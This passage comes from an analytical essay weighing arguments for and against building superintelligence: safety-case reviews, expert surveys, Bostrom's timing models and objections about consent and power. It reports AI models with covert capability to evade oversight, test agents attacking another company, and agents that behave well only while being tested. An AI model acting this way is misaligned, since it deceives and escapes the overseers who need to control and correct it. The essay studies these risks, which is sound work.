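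An outside review of one company's safety case gives firmer evidence than either opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had in mid-July. It assessed, among other things, the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, records that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

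Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight. The absence of observed sabotage is much less reassuring if that claim is false. For misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown, the report concludes only that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that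 Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument but did not test the company's models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

The verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it supports the control premise. Limited ability is a sound reason to think a model can't cause a catastrophe, but a superintelligence would not have that limit. Its builders would have to rely instead on alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers doubted.

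METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different part of Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but thought the company's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer.

Any company may find it hard to produce better evidence at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, "to put it generously". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on the test.

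One hopeful objection is that developers may not need a new science, since ordinary training already produces systems that mostly do what people want. RohanS (2026) largely shares this hope in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* RohanS gives a 90% chance that today's AI strikes a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs and, if it does, an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. Together, these estimates imply a 72% chance that early superintelligence will be mostly well-behaved.

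Yet RohanS thinks the existential risk would exceed 10% even then, because of the rare inputs on which such a system goes wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, disagreed and attributed most of the risk to systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Evidence of good everyday behaviour should count for more if Cotton-Barratt is right, since on RohanS's view a developer could have an excellent safety record until a rare input caused a catastrophe.

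Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a better objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades as organisations learned to use them. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. An organisation can limit that power through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown, even if nobody has solved alignment. They also doubt that a power-seeking system would gain much power unnoticed, because it would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones.

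People keep many dangerous machines safe in roughly this way. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Granting access in stages gives little protection against a system that can take access it hasn't been given. Outside monitoring and limits on permissions might still work, but only if developers make them strong enough to contain the system.

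In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved, and that very capable general AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and came into use in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about feasibility and timing. The acceleration that METR measured is evidence against a long wait, but it happened inside one AI company, and Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is about how slowly everyone else adopts new technology.

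### Whether an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get no second attempt at making superintelligence safe. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, as they did with aircraft and boilers. But AI developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. At some point they must trust the same methods on a system that is strong enough, and if the methods fail, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

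Yann LeCun disagrees, mainly because he expects development to be gradual. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, using arguments that a group of language models extracted from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a failure of computer security, but not from extinction.

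Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. Koçak and colleagues traced their dispute to how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The wider collection contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and most of the disagreement also concerned forecasts and causes rather than values. Guests on one podcast are a poor sample of expert opinion. But if the finding holds more widely, evidence could in principle settle much of the argument, though most of that evidence may come late.

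Other sceptics grant that superintelligence may be possible and misaligned, but deny that extinction would follow. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing itself. Kaveh, a physicist, argues that the physical world is unlike chess, where we can expect the stronger player to win without knowing how. An AI would have to move huge quantities of material to build a civilisation of machines, and it would have to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

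This is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of extinction by a particular date. It is less serious for someone who puts the risk at 10% and sets no deadline. Slow construction protects people only if they recognise the danger while they can still stop it, and a system could wait while they build the factories and robots for their own profit. Kaveh also says that the essay is not an argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

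Present-day AI is also unreliable, which would make it bad at conspiring. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts AI agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which began in carefully limited areas and became dependable through more than a decade of work. Agents have reached the public with great abilities but much less reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now but does not expect it to last, and companies have strong commercial reasons to close it.

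### How likely experts think it is

The largest survey on the question dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of the people they invited took part.

The survey put different versions of the extinction question to different groups. In one version, the median answer was a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median was also 5% when the question was limited to the next hundred years, and 10% when it specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

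The last result is odd because specifying a cause cannot make an event more likely, yet the median doubled. Different groups answered each version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the doubling does not reflect very settled opinions. All three versions also included permanent disempowerment, so they measured existential risk rather than extinction alone.

Another question is more relevant to the argument because it asked respondents to suppose that someone had built AI able to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues report that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A large minority of respondents thus accepted roughly the level of risk that the moderate version of the argument requires. Very few were nearly as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares.

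These answers are now dated. As Rendall and colleagues note, respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which many forecasters now consider late. Severin Field's more recent survey of 111 AI experts, from 2025, helps explain why opinions differ so much. Respondents fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on that idea, so a low risk estimate from someone who has never heard of it is weak evidence against their argument.

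Forecasters with strong records on other questions have been less worried about extinction from AI than AI experts have. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. Months of discussion between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

Individual estimates vary at least as much, and they often concern different events. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and on another occasion put the existential threat above 50%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two estimates from 2026. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, puts the chance that misalignment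 makes normal life impossible within a year at perhaps 20%, but that includes wars and other disasters that most people would survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In a 2024 essay, they argued that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, such as astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has neither, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. A good record on elections or wars doesn't show that a forecaster can judge an event that has never happened.

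They are right that the estimates are imprecise. Nobody can defend 10% over 3% on present evidence, and it is a mistake to treat a survey median as a measurement. But one in a million would also be a guess, and it would need more support because it implies much greater confidence. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

Defenders of the two versions of the argument can respond to the charge differently. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on how training works rather than on surveys, so critics have to answer the reasoning itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book to stress-test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand enough to decide, but did not try to establish whether the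 book is right. They concluded that people can base their case on direct measurements when uncertainty is low, but may have to use structural and theoretical arguments when it is extreme, and that these arguments still need a basis in fact.

Defenders of the moderate version don't need a precise estimate. They can say that nobody has shown the risk to be far below 10%, and that the people who want to build superintelligence should have to show it. Adamala and colleagues place the same burden of proof on people who want to create mirror bacteria. Surveys can't establish this rule, because it is about who should bear the burden of proof.

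### The benefits and the option of not building

The main objection to the benefits premise is that if superintelligence would cure diseases that are killing people today, more people would die during a delay. Defenders reply that most of the benefits would still be available after safety research caught up, whereas extinction would forfeit them permanently. This reply justifies a delay but not a permanent refusal, which is why the conclusion includes the word "now".

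A single company or country can decline to build superintelligence, but it can't ensure that nobody else does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The familiar objection that someone else will build it is therefore a serious one when only one party holds back. Scher and colleagues answer it with a draft treaty that would cover every country, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

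Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety, so some delay is possible despite competition. But a temporary slowdown by two companies is much more modest than a worldwide halt.

The option to halt may also disappear. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt could become impossible to verify as chips spread and AI speeds up AI research. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or drastic slowing within six to twelve months. A government that wants to keep the option open may therefore have to start tracking chips and preparing inspections before it has decided whether to halt.

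## How large a risk would rule out building

The argument against building superintelligence depends on the premise that the benefits do not justify the risk now. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about extinction from AI, challenges that premise in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He grants that the risk may be large, but argues that people alive today stand to gain so much that building could still be in their interest.

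### Surgery or Russian roulette

Roman Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play walks away unharmed, but Bostrom thinks humanity is in a worse position. He compares it to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure those diseases and reverse ageing.

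In Bostrom's first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

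Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general form of the threshold is

*x* = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. In the example *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the two weights are equal. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

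This result depends mostly on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence improved medicine but did not affect ageing, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, *m*₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third.

A risk of one third is still far more than the 10% on which the moderate version of the argument against building relies. At a 10% risk, a successful launch would have to add only about four and a half years to the average life to break even. If the only choice were between building now and never building, anyone who cares only about the life expectancy of existing people would therefore find 10% easy to accept. But people can also wait until building is safer, just as a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it.

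### The price of waiting

In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the chance of dying before the launch.

His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

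where *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should finally accept. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years.

The table gives some of his results. Where a cell has two entries, the first is the result with all future years valued equally, and the second with them discounted by 3% a year, so that later years of life count for less. A single entry means discounting makes no difference.

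| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now; never | Launch now; never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now; 29.1 years | 14.3 years; 75.8 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months; 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
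| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the risk small, while waiting barely reduces the risk if there is almost no progress. A long wait is favoured between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

Discounting usually lengthens the best wait before launch, because most of the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch lie in the distant future, while the years a failed launch would destroy start immediately. The effect is largest when safety research makes no progress. In that case, at a 50% risk, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after a launch would be much better, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for it.

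Bostrom also allows for caution. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, which suggests they value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. He combines moderate caution with 3% discounting and the assumption that life after launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should then wait 8.4 years and launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

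Bostrom's published table has no column for a 10% risk. At that risk, his formula without discounting favors launching at once if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year and people would live 1,400 years after a launch. If they would live 60 years instead, it gives a wait of a little over four years. So the disagreement between Bostrom and a moderate opponent of building depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and no one has data on that.

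The pattern matters more than the exact waiting times, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. At least one looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table without discounting gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", just after AGI becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

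In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, then 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk starts at 20%, people who could control the pace would do best to reach AGI as quickly as possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had let AGI arrive on schedule and not paused. The remaining risk would be about 10%.

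He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it widely, because a year's delay improves safety most at that point.

The advice to hurry depends on the windfall being large and on a clear separation between having a dangerous system and launching it. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, though he thinks his reasoning also applies to a gradual launch. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, which is a reason to doubt that pausing before launch would be safe. If a system can cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying it, much of the transition has already happened by the time the pause begins. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this problem with a superintelligence.

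Another version of the model adds safety tests. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly, but a single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is to launch early if the results are good and later if they are bad. In one scenario, this lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom points out that the tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests would also have to be reliable, and METR's review of Anthropic gives reason to doubt that current tests are.

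A badly run pause could do harm even if a perfect one would help, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap once it ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent because nobody feels ready to lift it.

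Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how likely each failure is, so his list doesn't show that pausing is worse than carrying on. He acknowledges that campaigns for a pause may also do good, for instance by attracting money for safety research. His list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. The kind he finds relatively attractive is one in which a leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

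But such a pause may be too short even by Bostrom's own model. He puts the current lead at a few months, while the best pause in the scenario above lasts 1.3 years. A pause that long would probably need an agreement between rivals, and Bostrom discusses the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

### State risk and transition risk

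A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. The risk of nuclear war, for example, adds up every year that countries keep nuclear weapons. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk in *Superintelligence*, is one that people run once, when they take a particular step. Launching superintelligence would carry a transition risk. Waiting can reduce it, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

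A successful launch might also end some state risks. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter engineered pandemics, dangers that the 2023 statement lists alongside AI. When a critic proposed extending lives by other means while waiting, Bostrom replied in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that civilisation might collapse first. A big nuclear war would be devastating for the people alive then, even if humanity eventually recovered. He added that if people could be made safe from such disasters as well as from ageing, their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

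This makes superintelligence a possible remedy for other risks, but the benefit counts only to the extent that safer measures, such as better vaccines and arms control, could not achieve the same thing. Bostrom, like Rendall and colleagues, also expects that the approach to AGI could itself raise these risks for a while. In his model that is a reason to keep the final pause short, but it could equally be a reason to approach AGI more slowly.

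A simple rule, offered as an illustration, makes the trade-off between the two kinds of risk easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a launch would end in extinction today, and let *m* be the yearly chance of dying before a later launch. A person who waits a year gains whatever safety research takes off *p*. The cost is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. It is therefore better to wait as long as

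yearly fall in *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *m* at 2.5%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.9, or about 2.2 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if a year of research would cut the risk from 10% to below about 7.8%. The rule omits the value of the year spent waiting, but one year is tiny compared with 1,400, and Bostrom's full formula gives almost the same answer.

The 2.5% figure is the chance that an individual dies. It is the right figure on the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might ever live. On that view, a person's death is still a loss, but it doesn't end humanity's future, and other people can still benefit from a later launch. The relevant *m* is then the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from some other cause before the launch.

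Nobody knows that chance. Suppose it is 0.1% a year, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. The right-hand side becomes 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.09 percentage points. Waiting another year would then be worthwhile even if research cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%.

Now suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so the risk falls from 10% to 9% in the first year. On the person-affecting view, that reduction is too small to justify waiting, and someone who holds this view should launch immediately. On the impersonal view, it is about eleven times what is needed to justify waiting, and someone who holds that view should wait about 22 years, until the risk is just under 1%, although well over a billion people would die in that time at today's death rate. The two can reach these different conclusions even if they agree completely about the danger of AI and the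 pace of safety research.

Other assumptions can bring the two views closer together. If the chance of extinction from other causes were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the wait on the impersonal view would shrink from 22 years to about 16 months. A person who thinks civilisation is already close to destroying itself may therefore favour haste for the sake of future generations. Bostrom also imagines people becoming confident that a medical advance will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to see a launch 50 years from now, and it might be in their interest to wait that long.

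Neither version of the rule supports a permanent ban as long as safety research can make progress and the other dangers persist. If humanity faces some fixed chance of extinction every year, it will eventually go extinct, so a sufficiently safe launch is better than waiting forever. Advocates of a permanent ban could answer that people may find other ways to remove those dangers.

### What Bostrom thinks, then and now

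Bostrom used to be known for the impersonal view. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) pointed out that a technologically advanced civilisation could spread through space and support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses a great many of them. He still argued that safety matters far more than speed, because the future could last for billions of years and a delay of some years would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

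The two papers start from different values, so they are consistent even though they seem to give opposite advice. Bostrom describes the earlier result in a footnote to the new paper and does not withdraw it. He had also planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view, but he left that for future work, which he warns "might never get done".

Bostrom wrote in the comments that he "would not argue" that the person-affecting view "is the correct stance", and that it is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. The paper also states that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

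Bostrom therefore does not conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, or even a 20% one, but some of the paper's wording encourages that misreading. In the conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one view of what matters. When the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speeding up, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

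### People who do not exist yet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, objected most bluntly, comparing ignoring future people to the attitude of someone who will kill anybody who stands between them and a longer life. He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. By the go/no-go test, a medieval alchemist should use an elixir that has a 5% chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. If one had done so, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

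Bostrom replied that governments in practice use an even narrower standard than the person-affecting view, since they care relatively little about foreigners, let alone people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Governments plan for climate change and store nuclear waste with later generations in mind. He was confident that almost any politician would consider universal infertility catastrophic, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life.

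Habryka's argument is stronger. Bostrom is right that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, but his results depend on almost total indifference to those generations, and even a little concern for them changes the results. Suppose that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice would let them wait about six and a half years instead of launching immediately, which would halve the risk to 5%.

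Some defenders of the person-affecting view think this kind of criticism is unfair. People can hold the view out of altruism, because they believe helping people who exist is more important than creating additional happy people. That is a serious position in ethics, but it doesn't remove the alchemist problem, because a gamble taken for the good of everyone alive can still deprive humanity of its entire future.

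### Killing most people to help a few

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom explains that *x* can be either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader noticed that the go/no-go model therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares about the future at all, it is better than a 97% chance that nobody survives, because the survivors could have descendants.

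Bostrom replied that the model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also care about how equal the outcomes are, and a lottery that kills most people and gives the rest many centuries of life is about as unequal as possible.

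These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but if it matters how people die and how the benefits are distributed, then a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The objection also applies at more realistic levels of risk. A 10% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as killing about 800 million people for certain, and few people would accept killing that many so that everyone else could live much longer.

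The model also has too few outcomes, since people either die as they do now, live much longer or die at the launch. One critic pointed out that superintelligence might instead obey a handful of powerful people, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Some such outcomes would be worse than death, so including them would lower the risk that people should accept. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. That is fair as a point about life expectancy, but on the impersonal view, surviving under a system that nobody can correct is itself an existential catastrophe.

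### Wanting the world to go on

Kulveit's main objection, which doesn't depend on counting future people, is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what matters to existing people. Bostrom measures how well things go for them in quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of their lives. But they also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

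Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that superintelligence might explain the world better than anyone can today. He thought the wish that the world should not end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

His last answer is the weakest. An existing person may hope that humanity will outlive her, and that hope is one of her interests, or at least one of her values. It therefore belongs in a person-affecting calculation too, unless only the length and quality of her life count. It is unclear how strong such hopes are. One of Bostrom's defenders argued that most people care far more about whether they or their parents will get Alzheimer's disease than about the long-term future, citing falling birth rates and weak action on climate change.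 That seems right about the distant future, but it is less convincing as evidence that people would hardly mind being the last generation.

### Consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that ordinary people want anything like what Bostrom's model assumes. He expects that if someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Saying that they are confused about what they really want, and launching superintelligence on their behalf, would be a kind of paternalism he rejects.

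Häggström also argues that Bostrom can't avoid responsibility by saying that he only worked out what one moral view implies, because he chose to publish this analysis and postpone the impersonal one when company leaders may be looking for reasons to hurry. This criticism is about Bostrom's priorities rather than his model, and it has some force because decisions about building superintelligence may come soon. But Häggström has resisted the impersonal calculations too. In a 2016 book, he said he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim about the enormous value of tiny reductions in existential risk. He partly objects to anyone settling such a question by multiplying probabilities by values.

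He proposes that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of the people exposed to it. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which even he says might be "a bit much". He asks at least for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent".

The surgery analogy is weakest on this point. A surgical patient has agreed to the operation, and the person who may die is the one who may be cured. Building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, few of whom have been asked. Kulveit similarly objected that the analogy puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably does make the final decision, but that setting out the trade-offs first still helps. People can study how a choice would affect various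 interests without deciding who ought to make it. He also thinks the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so knowing which way to push them is useful.

That defends the analysis but doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. The patients also have conflicting interests, as Bostrom recognises. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. By his formula, if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with about six years left does best to accept a launch at any risk below 61%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. No launch date is best for both, and averaging their interests exposes one of them to a risk that is against that person's own interest.

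Bostrom thinks fairness favours the person with six years left, because giving priority to the worst off usually means giving more weight to the old and the sick. He rejects the opposite idea, that someone who has lived seventy years has had a full life and is owed less. He argues that extra years seem less worth having in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

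If a majority refuses to consent to building superintelligence, people who would gladly have taken the risk will die of diseases it might have cured. Opponents of building have to explain why those deaths count for less in this decision than the deaths a failed launch would cause. One common answer is that exposing people to a new danger against their will is worse than leaving them in an old one that nobody imposed. Similarly, in medical ethics, a doctor may not perform a risky operation on someone who refuses it, even to obtain a cure that would save several others.

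Someone who accepts this answer can oppose a launch at a 10% risk, or even at 1%, without disputing Bostrom's arithmetic. But the answer makes the limit depend on what people agree to, not just on the size of the risk. If most of the world understood the odds and voted to go ahead, Häggström's condition would be met, and an opponent would need another reason to refuse.

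## Reasons not to build that do not depend on extinction

Some people would object to building superintelligence even if the risk of extinction were tiny or most of the world voted to build it. They think that nobody can properly test such a machine, that its owners would have too much power, that it would leave ordinary people without work or influence, or that it would be a substitute for God.

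### Nothing to test it against

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can adequately test AGI for safety. Engineers ordinarily decide what a product is for and where people will use it, then test whether it does that job under those conditions. A hospital, for example, can run a fracture-detecting program on X-rays it has already diagnosed and count the mistakes. AGI has no particular job because its makers want it to do everything. No set of tests could cover all its uses, and nobody can say in advance what would count as a fault in each of them. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

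They argue that testing requires a defined purpose, and that people shouldn't build something so powerful if they can't test it. The companies' own definitions lend some support to the first premise. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* compares several of them to show that the builders don't agree on what they are building. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which covers most of the labour market. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI more exactly, but their scores measure what a system can do, and a safety engineer also needs to know what it must never do.

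A critic can reply that people rely on general-purpose things all the time. Nobody can test a new doctor on every patient she will see, so hospitals examine her on a sample of cases and then supervise her. Developers could treat a general AI system the same way, with the monitoring and restricted permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This is a good answer for today's chatbots, to which the engineering objection also applies, but a weaker one for superintelligence, because supervision works only if the supervisors can spot a serious mistake and stop it.

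Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024), who worry about loss of control, reach a similar conclusion about testing. They argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A very capable planning agent may recognise a harmless test and behave well until it is over, while a test realistic enough to fool it also gives it a chance to do real harm. Such a system could also lack a specification, which is the problem that worries Gebru and Torres.

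Most of *The TESCREAL Bundle* is about motives. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to these ideologies, and the ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs explains anything. The engineering objection doesn't depend on who is right, because people's reasons for wanting a machine don't affect whether anyone can test it.

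### Who would control it

If researchers found a way to prove that a superintelligence would do exactly what its controllers wanted, the engineering objection would be much weaker, but the objection about power would be stronger.

Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers to fire on crowds, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay for both, and any of these people may refuse. An obedient superintelligence could do much of their work and plan better than any opposition, so its controllers could ignore everyone else. This is a reason not to build one if the controllers' advantage would be large and lasting, and if no law or institution could hold them to account once they had it.

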